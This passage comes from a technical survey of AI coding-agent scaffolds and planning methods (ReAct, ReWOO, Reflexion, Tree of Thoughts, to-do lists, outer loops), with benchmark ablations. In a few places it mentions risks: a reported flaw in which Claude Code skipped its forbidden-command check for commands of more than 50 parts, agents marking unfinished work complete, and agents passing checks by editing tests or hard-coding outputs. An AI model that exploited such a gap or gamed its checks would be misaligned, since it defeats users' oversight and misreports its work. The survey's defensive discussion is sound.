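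**Summarizing** uses an extra model call to condense the old conversation. LangChain's version keeps recent messages as they are and compresses only the older ones. The summary may omit a requirement from the first turn that looks unimportant at the time but matters later. Joshi therefore recommends that the scaffold reload standing rules from their original source after each summary.

**Retrieval** stores text outside the prompt and searches it by meaning, as BabyAGI did with its task results. A common measure compares the query's embedding *q* with the embedding *d* of each stored passage by the angle between them:

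similarity = (*q* · *d*)/(|*q*| |*d*|)

The value is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The program adds the highest-scoring passages to the prompt. But similar passages aren't always useful, and the search can miss ones that are. For example, a search for "why does the login test fail" could easily miss a note that session tokens expire after 60 seconds, even if that is the cause.

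Sending fewer tokens doesn't always save as much money as the table suggests, because any change to the middle of the history prevents the server from using its cache for everything after that point. Sending the full history preserves almost all the savings from caching, while a scaffold that cleared one old result on every turn would lose a lot of them. This is a good reason to clear many results at once and then leave the history unchanged for a while.

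### The code around Claude Code's loop

Anthropic doesn't publish a detailed description of Claude Code's architecture. *Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) works it out from the source code of version 2.1.88, which *Harness Engineering* describes as a "circulated" snapshot. Claude Code had reached version 2.1.309 by November, so some details have probably changed.

The central loop is close to the minimal one, except that the program shortens the context if necessary before each model call and checks permission before each tool call. As in Codex, a reply without a tool call normally ends the turn. No separate planner chooses the next action.

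Nearly all of the code lies outside this loop. Liu and colleagues quote a community estimate that 1.6 percent of the code is AI decision logic and the rest is supporting infrastructure. The exact figure depends on what counts as decision logic, but the subsystems they describe make the general proportion believable. Lines of code are also a better measure of engineering effort than of effect on results.

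**Permissions** are one of Claude Code's largest subsystems. Rules that forbid an action override rules that allow it, and in the default mode the user has to approve most operations. Anthropic found that users accept about 93 percent of these requests, which makes approval alone weak protection, so Claude Code adds other safeguards, including an optional classifier that judges tool calls and a sandbox that restricts commands. When the classifier or a rule blocks an action, the model receives the reason and can try something safer.

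These layers are less independent than they look. Security researchers found that when a command had more than 50 parts, Claude Code didn't check each part against the forbidden list. It showed one general approval request instead, because checking every part had frozen the interface.

Claude Code's memory consists mostly of plain text files named CLAUDE.md, which hold standing instructions at the organization, user or project level. Claude Code also saves its own notes. A model call scans the headers of the memory files and picks up to five that seem relevant, instead of searching by embedding, so users can read and edit everything the agent might recall. The instructions in CLAUDE.md reach the model as part of the conversation, so the model may fail to follow them; code enforces only the permission rules.

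Up to five methods of **context management** run before each model call, from the cheapest to the most drastic:

1. Replace oversized tool results with references to stored copies.
2. Trim older parts of the history.
3. Compress individual items, taking the server's cache into account.
4. Show the model a condensed view of the history while keeping the full version.
5. Have the model write a summary, if the prompt is still too long.

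After a summary, the program adds the current plan back into the prompt from its own records, so the plan can survive even if the summary leaves it out. *CTXAgent* (2026) lists a simpler pair of methods for version 2.1.301: trimming tool results and summarizing near the context window's limit.

**Extensions** come in four kinds. MCP servers add tools. Skills are instruction files that the model can load for a particular job, and until then only their short descriptions take up space in the prompt. Hooks are code that runs at set moments, such as before a tool call, and normally adds nothing to the prompt. Plugins are packages that can bundle the other three, so the word no longer means what it did for ChatGPT in 2023.

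Claude Code can also start subagents. Each normally begins with a fresh context window and returns only its final response, which keeps its file readings and failed attempts out of the main agent's prompt. However, running several agents can use many more tokens in total. Teams of Claude Code agents use about seven times as many tokens as a standard session when they work in plan mode, where they must present a plan for approval before acting.

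The surrounding code is hard to get right. Joshi turned the catalogue's 30 design decisions into a checklist and applied it to a scaffold Joshi had built. The scaffold passed eleven items and failed fourteen, and five went untested. In one failure, it could store a reply as complete when the connection had closed before the model finished. This is one developer's assessment of one program, but the faults are ordinary ones that a better model would not fix.

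### Four open scaffolds

Other developers have put different features around the loop. In *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses*, Grootendorst (2026) compared the source code of four open-source scaffolds (Pi, OpenCode, Hermes and OpenClaw) in November 2026. All four can read and edit files and run code. Hermes and OpenClaw also act as personal assistants, with chat connections, personal memory and scheduled wake-ups.

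Pi is the smallest. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) describes a loop with four tools, which run commands and read, write and edit files. The model decides when to stop, and no code checks that decision. According to *Skill Roulette* (2026), Pi leaves subagents, plan mode, permission prompts and task lists to extensions or outside workflows. The project's website, Earendil's *Pi Coding Agent*, presents this as a feature because users can add only what suits how they work. It also means new users get no approval step before a command runs.

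OpenCode is a more complete product that includes subagents. A shared server runs the agent, and different client programs connect to it to provide the user interface. It has the same stopping rule as Pi.

Hermes places more emphasis on learning from past work. It saves skills to its memory, so the prompt for a later job can include instructions from an earlier one. This lets it reuse a plan across runs without changing the model's weights.

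OpenClaw runs continuously in the background and connects to more than 30 chat channels. Liu and colleagues found that this setting led to a different approach to safety from Claude Code's. Claude Code checks each action, while OpenClaw mainly controls who can message the agent and treats its operator as trusted. Sandboxing is optional in OpenClaw. Its memory also differs from Claude Code's, with optional search that combines embeddings and keywords.

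A system can also combine more than one of the four designs. In the version that Liu and colleagues studied, OpenClaw ran a Pi-based agent inside its own software and could also pass work to Claude Code or Codex. An OpenClaw user may therefore rely on two scaffolds at once, each with its own rules for what the model receives and when it stops.

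## Which planning methods can be built into a loop?

BabyAGI's task queue is one way to build planning into an agent loop. Researchers published several others between late 2022 and mid-2023, and coding agents have since added to-do lists and outer loops that restart the agent. The designs differ mainly in when the model writes the plan and what can change it.

The differences show up in a small task from ALFWorld, a text-based game in which an agent types commands to move around a simulated home. The agent has to examine a mug under a desk lamp, in a room with 18 places to look, including two desks, six drawers and six shelves. The mug and the lamp are both on desk 1, but the agent learns what a place contains only by going there. Three actions are enough: go to desk 1, take the mug, and turn on the lamp. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) includes two attempts at this task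 by a real agent.

| Design | Who orders the steps | When the plan can change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | The model, one action at a time | After every observation | One call per step, with a growing prompt |
| Plan-and-execute | The model, in an opening call | When the program requests a new plan | The planning calls, plus a small loop for each step |
| ReWOO | The model, in an opening call | Not during the run | Two calls, plus the tools |
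| Reflexion | The model, as in ReAct | After every observation and between attempts | Every failed attempt, plus a call to write each lesson |
| Tree of Thoughts | A search algorithm, using the model's ratings | Until the search ends | Often hundreds of calls |
| To-do list | The model, by rewriting a stored list | On any turn | A tool call for each update |
| Outer loop | The agent inside the loop | During each run and between runs | Every run until a check passes |

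### ReAct

ReAct is short for reasoning and acting. An ordinary agent chooses each action from a set *A*, based on its context. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, enlarged that set with *L*, the set of all possible pieces of text:

*Â* = *A* ∪ *L*

A choice from *L* is a thought. It doesn't change the room, but the program adds it to the context, so the next call can build on it. The table condenses the first attempt that Shinn and colleagues printed, in which a ReAct agent used GPT-3.

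| Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Find a mug, then a lamp. Check the drawers first. | Go to drawer 1, and later the other drawers | No mug |
| (none) | Go to desk 1 | A mug, a desk lamp and four other objects |
| Take the mug. | Take the mug | The agent has the mug |
| Now find a lamp. Try the desks. | Go to desk 1 | Nothing happens, as the agent is already there |
| (none) | Go to desk 2 | An alarm clock, a bowl, another mug and two pencils |
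| I have found a lamp. Use it. | Use the lamp | Nothing happens |

The agent tried the lamp once more and failed. Its plan was reasonable, but the model sent the agent to desk 2 while the prompt still listed the lamp among the objects on desk 1. Unlike BabyAGI's prompts, which left out earlier results, this prompt included the result the model needed, and the model didn't use it.

A ReAct agent can change its plan after every observation, which is useful in a room it hasn't explored. However, it needs at least one model call per action.

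Yao and colleagues tested ReAct with PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time. It completed 71 percent of 134 ALFWorld tasks with the best of six prompts, but at most 45 percent when they deleted the thoughts from the examples in the prompts. On WebShop, a simulated online store, ReAct bought a product that met every requirement 40.0 percent of the time, compared with 30.1 percent without thoughts.

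ReAct did less well on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. It answered 27.4 percent correctly, compared with 29.4 percent for the same model using chain of thought without access to Wikipedia. Yao and colleagues read a sample of the failures. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56 percent of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. But 47 percent of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, compared with 16 percent for chain of thought, and one frequent error was repeating the same thought and action. The best score, 35.1 percent, came from switching to a majority vote among several chains of thought when ReAct ran out of steps.

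### Did the thoughts or the examples help?

ReAct's prompts for ALFWorld included two solved examples of the same task type as the new task. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, suspected that these examples mattered more than the thoughts. They changed the examples in several ways and measured the percentage of ALFWorld tasks that four newer models completed.

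| Model | Original ReAct prompt | All thoughts moved to the start | Thoughts with no useful content | Both examples from another task type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7 | 61.9 | 41.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 6.6 |

The drop in the last column is very large given that the task types share up to 80 percent of their actions. In a further test, GPT-3.5 Instruct fell from 52 to 9 percent when the examples were about putting one object somewhere and the new task was to put two objects there. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly imitating the examples. They also found that all three GPT models did better when the thoughts came in one block at the start, which undercuts the idea that the benefit comes from alternating thoughts and actions.

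The examples' similarity to the new task can explain much of ReAct's overall success rate, but it can't explain why ReAct beat acting alone in the original experiment, because Yao and colleagues built both prompts from the same solved examples. Verma and colleagues didn't run a version without thoughts. In their closest test, they replaced the thoughts with an empty phrase. Success rates barely changed for the two GPT-3.5 models and rose for GPT-4, but fell from 56.6 to 30 percent for Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus each attempted only 60 tasks, so gaps of 10 or 15 points could be chance, but Claude 3 Opus's drop is probably too large for that. The content of the thoughts therefore seems to have mattered for at least one model.

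The criticism applies most directly to how people prompted ReAct agents at the time. Coding agents now usually work from general instructions and their training, without two solved examples of the same kind of task. They still rely on a single growing history of thoughts and actions, and Bui describes OpenDev's loop as ReAct with optional thinking and self-critique phases before each action.

### Writing the whole plan first

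ReWOO, whose name stands for "reasoning without observation", goes to the opposite extreme. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, divided the work into three parts:

1. The Planner, a single model call, writes every step in advance. It uses placeholders such as `#E1` for results that don't exist yet.
2. The Workers, which are tools or other model calls, carry out the steps and fill in the placeholders.
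3. The Solver, a final model call, receives the plan and the results and writes the answer.

One of their test questions was whether the Speaker of the US House of Representatives was older than the previous year's Speaker. The Planner can write the steps without knowing either name: find this year's Speaker in a document (`#E1`), search the web for last year's (`#E2`), look up the ages of `#E1` and `#E2`, and compare them.

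This saves tokens because the program doesn't send the whole history again at each step. Suppose the fixed part of the prompt (instructions, examples and question) has *P* tokens, and each of *k* steps adds *s* tokens. The total input is then roughly

ReAct: *kP* + *sk*(*k* − 1)/2

ReWOO: 2*P* + *ks*

With *P* = 1,500 and *s* = 200, a five-step task takes 9,500 input tokens with ReAct and 4,000 with ReWOO. A 20-step task takes 68,000 with ReAct and 7,000 with ReWOO.

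Xu and colleagues compared ReWOO with ReAct on six public benchmarks, using GPT-3.5 Turbo. ReWOO used 64 percent fewer tokens, and its average accuracy was 2.6 percentage points higher. The largest saving was on HotpotQA, where ReAct's prompt repeated six solved examples at every step. Caching now makes this repetition much cheaper, so the difference in cost would probably be smaller.

Surprisingly, ReWOO did slightly better than ReAct even though it plans before seeing any tool results. Xu and colleagues examined 100 failures of each design on HotpotQA and found bad reasoning in 76 of ReAct's and 51 of ReWOO's. After a failed search, ReAct often switched back and forth between two tools until the context window was full. When the researchers made every tool return "No evidence found", ReAct's accuracy fell from 40.8 percent to zero, while ReWOO still answered 13.2 percent correctly. A typical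 ReWOO error was to plan a step around information that the previous step didn't return, such as a person's age. On trivia questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo did better without either design, scoring 80.6 percent with no tools or plan, compared with 66.6 percent with ReWOO and 59.4 percent with ReAct.

ReWOO is poorly suited to the mug task because the Planner has no information about where anything is, so its plan has to visit all 18 places. The run takes only two main model calls, but many of its actions are wasted. Xu and colleagues give a similar ALFWorld task, putting a vase in a safe, as an example where planning without observations is impractical.

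Plan-and-execute is a compromise in which an opening call writes a short plan, such as "find the mug, find the lamp, use the lamp while holding the mug". A small ReAct loop then carries out each step, and the program can request a new plan after any of them. The method works only if each step passes enough information to the next. If the first loop returns "I have the mug" without mentioning the lamp next to it, the second loop has to search the room again.

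Some coding agents avoid blind planning by letting the planner explore first. OpenDev's plan mode gives the model tools to read files but not to change them. In the mug task, a planner with similar limits could visit the desks without picking anything up, and its plan would then contain only the three necessary actions. Exploring takes extra calls, but a person can check the finished plan before the agent changes anything.

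### Reflexion

Reflexion lets an agent fail and try again with a written lesson. Shinn and colleagues built it around agents such as ReAct:

1. The agent attempts the task.
2. An evaluator decides whether the attempt has failed. In ALFWorld, this was a simple rule that looked for an action repeated more than three times with the same response, or for more than 30 actions in total.
3. After a failure, a model call receives the record of the attempt and writes a lesson.
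4. The program stores the lesson, resets the room and starts again with up to three recent lessons in the prompt.

After the failed attempt at the mug task, the model wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, that the lamp was on desk 1, and that it would go there first. On the second attempt, the agent went straight to desk 1, took the mug and turned on the lamp.

The diagnosis was wrong, because the second attempt succeeded in the same order as before, with the mug first and the lamp second. The lamp's location was the part that helped. A lesson can therefore help the next attempt succeed even if it wrongly explains the last one.

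With Reflexion, the agent completed 130 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks within 12 attempts. A ReAct agent that also retried but wrote no lessons stopped improving after six or seven attempts and ended about 22 percentage points lower. This is good evidence that writing lessons helps, but each attempt began in a freshly reset room, and an agent that has sent an email or deleted a customer's records can't start over that way.

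Reflexion also raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, from 80.1 to 91.0 percent. There the agent wrote its own tests, ran them and used the results to write each lesson. An ablation on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust separated the two parts:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 60 percent |
| Lessons without tests | 52 percent |
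| Tests without lessons | 60 percent |
| Tests and lessons | 68 percent |

Eight percentage points here amounts to only four problems, so the exact differences are uncertain. The pattern is still plausible, because the agent kept editing programs that already worked when it had no tests.

Bad tests also hurt Reflexion's performance. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, Reflexion scored 77.1 percent, while GPT-4 on its own scored 80.1 percent. About 16 percent of the solutions that passed the agent's tests were wrong, compared with 1.4 percent on HumanEval. On WebShop, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts because the agent wasn't improving and its lessons weren't useful.

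People still use Reflexion. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a Reflexion agent that runs the evaluator after every action, so the model can write a new plan without waiting for the whole attempt to fail.

### How well models correct themselves

The Rust result is one case of a more general problem. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, with no outside information about whether they were right. GPT-4's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 after one round of review and 89.0 after two, while the number of model calls rose from one to five. GPT-3.5's score on a test of common sense fell from 75.8 to 38.1 percent after one round.

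Scores rose when the program stopped the review as soon as the answer matched the correct one, but there is no need to use the model when the correct answer is already available. Huang and colleagues point out that Reflexion relied on this kind of help. The criticism is fair for HotpotQA, where Shinn and colleagues checked each attempt against the correct answer. It is weaker for ALFWorld, where a simple rule detected failures, and for programming, where the agent ran tests it had written.

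Some arithmetic shows why reviewing can hurt a good model. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first, *f* the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and *b* the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy after the review is

*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

The review improves accuracy only if *f*/*b* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). If half the answers are right at first, the review has to fix wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. At GPT-4's initial accuracy of 95.5 percent, it has to fix wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

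Huang and colleagues also asked whether the extra calls could be used better. They tested a debate in which copies of GPT-3.5 criticized each other's answers. With nine responses per question, the debate scored 83.0 percent on GSM8K, compared with 88.2 percent for a majority vote among nine separate answers.

Later work has qualified these findings but not overturned them. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) takes the opposite position. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) recommends evaluating each combination of model, task and procedure separately, because results differ between tasks. The prompts in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) tell the model to keep its original logic if the review finds no errors, which should lower *b*.

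Models can also be trained to correct themselves, as in SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning over several rounds of answering. But *AhaPro* (November 2026) still describes self-correction without outside feedback as unreliable, and notes that models do better when told where the error is. A loop that runs a test suite provides some of this information, because an error report often identifies the faulty line.

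### Tree of Thoughts

The designs so far follow one line of reasoning at a time. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) had the model propose several partial solutions, rate them and continue from the best. The main test was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). A solution takes three equations, and each level of the tree adds one, so the tree is three levels deep.

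The algorithm has four settings: the depth *T*, the number *k* of next steps proposed from each partial solution (the branching factor), the number *v* of ratings for each proposal, and the number *b* of partial solutions kept at each level.

```
kept = [problem]
repeat T times:
    candidates = []
    for each partial solution in kept:
        add propose(partial solution)      # 1 call gives k next steps
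    for each candidate in candidates:
        score = sum of v ratings           # v calls
    kept = the b candidates with the highest scores
answer = write_up(best candidate)          # 1 call
```

The first level starts from one state and each later level from *b*, so the program expands 1 + *b*(*T* − 1) states. Each expansion takes one call to propose next steps and *kv* calls to rate them. The total is

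[1 + *b*(*T* − 1)](1 + *kv*) + 1

For the Game of 24, *T* = 3, *b* = 5 and *v* = 3. The number of proposals varies, but with *k* = 8, one puzzle takes 11 × 25 + 1 = 276 calls. If the program discarded no states, it would expand 1 + 8 + 64 = 73 states and make 1,826 calls.

GPT-4 solved 74 percent of 100 fairly hard puzzles with tree search, compared with 4 percent using an ordinary chain of thought. About 60 percent of the chains of thought made the puzzle unsolvable with their first equation, and a chain of thought in that experiment could not go back. With 100 chains of thought per puzzle, at least one was correct for 49 percent of the puzzles. This sampling cost $0.47 per puzzle, while the tree search cost $0.74.

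Good proposals mattered more than good ratings. When GPT-4 made the proposals and GPT-3.5 rated them, the success rate was 64 percent, but it was only 31 percent with the roles reversed. Bad ratings can still make a search fail. In a test with small crosswords, GPT-4 sometimes rejected a correct branch because it didn't recognize a rare word such as "agend". *AhaPro* cites later research on mathematical reasoning in which searches also ranked candidates wrongly and discarded valid paths.

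Unlike the tasks in BabyAGI's queue, each option has a score. The model assigns the scores, and ordinary code does the sorting.

In the mug task, the model has to guess what is on each desk, so more search only compares more guesses. In the Game of 24, arithmetic gives the exact result of each step. Suppose the search covers three steps, proposes three options from each state, rates each once and keeps two. It makes (1 + 2 × 2)(1 + 3) + 1 = 21 model calls before the agent moves. The agent could search over real actions instead, but it would need a way to undo them. It can easily revert edits to a file under version control, but it can't take back a message someone has already read.

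### To-do lists in coding agents

Current coding agents use a simpler kind of plan. The scaffold gives the model a tool for writing a to-do list, stores the list and shows it to the model again later. The model can rewrite the list on any turn.

A copy of Claude Code's system prompt from January 2026, posted by chigkim (2026) in *Claude-Code System Prompt*, tells the model to use its task list very often, break large tasks into smaller steps, and mark each item complete as soon as it is done. It also warns that without the list the model "may forget to do important tasks". In one example, the user asks the model to run a build and fix any errors. The model starts the list with those two items and adds ten more when the build produces ten errors.

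These rules are text in a prompt, so they work only if the model follows them. The model chooses the order, and it can skip an item, mark unfinished work as complete or do something that isn't on the list. BabyAGI's program at least took the next task from the front of its queue, but Claude Code's list is only a reminder for the model and a progress report for the user.

For the mug task, the model might write "find mug", "find lamp" and "use lamp on mug". On reaching desk 1, it could change the second item to "lamp is on desk 1". That note would probably have prevented the failure in the first ReAct attempt, but the model could have written it only if it had noticed the lamp.

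Updating the list adds only a few tokens, because Claude Code's prompt allows several tool calls in one reply and an update can share a model call with the next action. The list helps most in long sessions, when the original request is far back in the prompt or a summary has replaced it. Bui reports that a model follows its first instructions less closely as a long session goes on, and OpenDev counters this by inserting short reminders when they become relevant. Showing the list again similarly reminds the model of its plan.

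### Loop engineering

The methods described so far run within an agent's own loop, or in a few retries around it. An outer loop treats the whole agent as one step. It starts the agent, checks the result, and starts the agent again if the check fails. In June 2026, programmers began to call designing such loops "loop engineering", and the advice to stop prompting coding agents and instead design loops that prompt them reached several million people in a day.

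Macedo defines a loop as a reusable specification with a trigger, a goal, a check, a stopping rule and a memory. One example loop raises test coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests execute. On each turn, the agent picks the file with the lowest coverage and writes one test. It confirms that the test fails on faulty code and passes on correct code, and it keeps the test only if nothing else broke. The loop ends when a command reports full coverage, when two turns bring no progress, or when it reaches a turn limit.

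The person who writes the specification decides what counts as finished and may set some ordering rules, such as "lowest coverage first". The agent decides everything else. Macedo recommends a loop only when the result of one turn changes what the next turn should do. Otherwise, a scheduled prompt is simpler and does the same job.

For the mug task, a Ralph loop would start each run with the same prompt and a file of notes. After the failed run, the file might record that drawers 1 to 6 had no mug and that the lamp was on desk 1. This is close to Reflexion, but the check comes from the game, and the notes aren't limited to three recent lessons.

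Of the fifty published loop designs that Macedo classified, 78 percent needed a person to start them, and only 32 percent made much use of lasting memory. 74 percent named the different ways a run can end, such as success, blocked or out of budget, so that a loop that runs out of budget doesn't report success. Macedo didn't run the loops, so these figures don't show how well they work.

An outer loop depends heavily on its check, because repeated attempts give a wrong result more chances to pass. Suppose each run succeeds with probability *p*, correct results always pass, and wrong results pass with probability *e*. If the runs are independent, the share of accepted results that are wrong is

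(1 − *p*)*e*/[*p* + (1 − *p*)*e*]

With *e* = 5 percent, about 10 percent of accepted results are wrong when *p* is 30 percent, and about 49 percent when *p* is 5 percent. Results that pass the same check can therefore be much less reliable on hard tasks than on easy ones.

An agent can also make the check pass without doing the work, for example by editing a test or hard-coding the expected output. Macedo recommends using tests that the agent has never worked against and, when a model has to judge the result, using a different model from the one that produced it. For shorter jobs, Macedo's tool has a `/goal` command, in which a fast model compares the stopping condition with what the agent has shown in the conversation. This is convenient but weaker than rerunning the tests, because the fast model has access only to the conversation.

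Costs multiply when one loop runs inside another. If an outer loop allows ten runs and each run can start an inner loop of ten, one request can lead to 100 agent runs. Macedo suggests tracking the cost per accepted change, which is total spending divided by the number of changes that pass the check. If a run costs $2 and one in four produces an accepted change, each accepted change costs $8, not counting the time someone spends reviewing it.

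## Do explicit plans and other added parts improve an agent's results?

Researchers who invent a planning method often test its parts on a single model. *M-Plan* (2026), for example, describes a planner with several helper modules and reports that each improved results on planning puzzles. But the paper tested the modules' individual effects only on Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized open model, so a stronger model might not need the same modules.

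Several experiments from 2026 compared different models as well as different parts added to the agent. They found that a stored plan can help a weak model finish its work, while strong models solve about as many tasks without one. The value of other parts also depends on the model, and some make results worse.

### One loop with interchangeable parts

For *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a coding agent with a fixed ReAct loop and three parts they could change: a stored plan, the context management method and the tool set. They ran it with four open models. Three were versions of Nvidia's Nemotron-3, with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters, and the fourth was Mistral-Medium-3.5, with 128 billion. Each model attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with up to 300 steps per task.

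Five ways of handling the history, each at four window sizes, make 20 settings. One more setting removed the plan, and another left the agent with only a shell, the command line programmers use to run programs. Across four models and two benchmarks, these 22 settings give 176 combinations.

The plan is essentially a to-do list, which the program requests on the first turn and includes in every later prompt. Fan and colleagues removed it by deleting the planning tool and all instructions and reminders about it. The models could still plan in their own reasoning, so the comparison measures the value of the stored plan, not planning in general.

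| Benchmark | Model | Solved without plan | Solved with plan | Cost per task without plan | Cost per task with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 | $0.34 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 | $3.14 |
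| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Nemotron-3 30B | 9.0% | 13.5% | $0.08 | $0.14 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Nemotron-3 120B | 28.1% | 28.1% | $0.38 | $0.28 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Nemotron-3 550B | 46.1% | 44.9% | $2.52 | $2.43 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 39.3% | 37.1% | $3.71 | $2.22 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the plan raised the smallest model's score from 68 tasks to 126. For the two strongest models, it cut the cost by about 30 percent and lowered success by 2 points or less. For Nemotron-3 120B, the plan raised the cost on one benchmark and lowered it on the other, but didn't improve success on either.

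### Why the plan had opposite effects

Fan and colleagues used a language model to label every turn by what the agent was doing, such as locating the fault, fixing it or checking the fix. The smallest model's median run on SWE-bench Verified lasted 5 turns without a plan and 40 turns with one. The share of its runs that ended before it had edited any file was 68.6 percent without the plan and 27.8 percent with it.

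The strong models nearly always made an edit, but they spent many turns checking it. The plan shortened Nemotron-3 550B's median run from 108 turns to 74 and Mistral's from 68 to 53. Most of the turns it removed were repeated checks.

In both cases, the plan mainly affected when the agent stopped. This makes sense because the plan is a list that appears in every prompt and shows which steps remain, if any. For the smallest model, a simple reminder not to stop before editing a file might have worked nearly as well. Fan and colleagues didn't test such a reminder, so their experiment can't separate the benefit of having a plan from that of being prompted to continue.

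Dividing each cost by the success rate gives the cost per solved task. On SWE-bench Verified, the plan lowered this cost from about $4.90 to $3.50 for Nemotron-3 550B and from $6.70 to $4.60 for Mistral. For the smallest model, the cost rose from about $0.15 to $0.36 because the plan also prolonged many runs that failed.

### Plans written by developers

Many scaffolds also include a plan that their developers wrote. The plan in the prompt of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, is to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug and check the fix. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) tested eight plan settings with four models in 21,120 runs, keeping the rest of SWE-agent fixed.

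Removing the plan lowered success for all four models. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini and for Devstral-small, a compact coding model, because both followed much of the same procedure without instructions. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 had larger drops. Without the plan, they mostly read and changed the code, skipping some or all of the testing.

When the researchers deleted only the step for reproducing the bug from the plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small solved fewer issues than they did with no plan at all, and they wrote tests to reproduce the bug less consistently. The omission seems to have worked like an instruction to skip the step. DeepSeek-R1's results are harder to interpret, because in 349 of its runs with this plan it wrote tool calls in a format that the program couldn't read.

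Extra steps in the plan could also hurt results. DeepSeek-V3 did worse when the plan included running the project's existing tests at the start, probably because the long test output distracted it from the bug. But repeating the standard plan every five steps raised success for every model, which fits the idea that a plan loses influence as the history after it grows.

Even the standard plan sometimes hurt results. In 96 cases, a model solved an issue only without the plan. The researchers read such cases and found that the plan had often led the model to write a faulty test and then spend the run trying to satisfy it. However, only 31 of the 96 cases remained after they excluded issues whose outcome varied between identical runs.

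### How much could be chance?

Agents' results vary so much between runs that small differences are hard to interpret. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues ran the standard plan three times on 497 issues from SWE-bench Verified. Depending on the model, between 19 and 42 percent of the issues had different outcomes across the runs.

Fan and colleagues ran each setting only once per task. They compared success rates with McNemar's test, which ignores tasks that had the same outcome in both settings and checks whether the rest split more unevenly than coin flips would. Nemotron-3 550B, for example, solved ten fewer SWE-bench tasks with the plan. Suppose it solved 40 tasks only without the plan and 30 only with it. In 70 coin flips, the difference between heads and tails has a standard deviation of √70 ≈ 8.4, so chance could easily produce a difference of 10.

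Of the eight comparisons with and without a plan, only the smallest model's gain on SWE-bench Verified was statistically significant. That model's gain on Terminal-Bench was four tasks. The plan may still have affected the strong models, even though their differences weren't significant. With the made-up numbers above, the 95 percent range runs from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 1.

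The tests covered success rates but not costs. The savings on SWE-bench Verified are still probably real, because turns and tool calls fell by almost a quarter for both strong models, which come from different companies.

### Context management

The baseline for context management was an agent that had none and failed as soon as its history outgrew the context window. The table shows how many percentage points the agents with context management gained over this baseline, averaged across the four models.

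| Window | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 35.7 | 9.5 |
| 64,000 tokens | 15.9 | 7.5 |
| 96,000 tokens | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| 128,000 tokens | 2.7 | 2.8 |

Most of the benefit came from avoiding overflow. With the smallest context window, 78.7 percent of the unmanaged runs on SWE-bench Verified overflowed, and most ended while the agent was still looking for the fault. With the largest window, only 8.7 percent overflowed. The managed agents got further because they never overflowed, but at the same point in a run they behaved much like the unmanaged one.

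These gains are large partly because the unmanaged agent had no way to limit its context. A developer who already uses some form of context management will probably gain much less by switching to another. The four methods that Fan and colleagues tested had similar success rates overall, but one was the cheapest in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. It first replaced old tool outputs with placeholders, then wrote a summary only if the history was still too long.

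Keeping a recoverable copy of the removed outputs didn't help. In 36 of the 64 settings that included a tool for recovering them, the model never used it. Adding the tool to the placeholder method lowered average success by 0.4 points.

Keeping too little or too much history can lower an agent's success rate. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) reports an ablation of an agent that operates a computer from screenshots. On 93 tasks that each involved several applications, success fell by 6.6 percentage points when the agent kept only the latest screenshot and by 5.5 when it kept all of them. Each figure comes from a single run and amounts to five or six tasks.

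Stored information can matter more when the model has no other way to get it. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) describes tasks in which actions have side effects that the tools don't report. The scaffold works out rules about these side effects from earlier runs and stores them. Removing the rules lowered the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 75 to 40 percent, while removing the scaffold's record of the current state lowered it only to 65 percent. The ablation tested only GLM-5.3-Flash, but a stronger model would also have to learn the hidden rules somehow.

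### Ready-made tools or a bare shell

Fan and colleagues' standard tools include separate functions for reading, searching and editing files. A shell can do all of this too, but the model has to write the commands itself. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, and every case included the plan.

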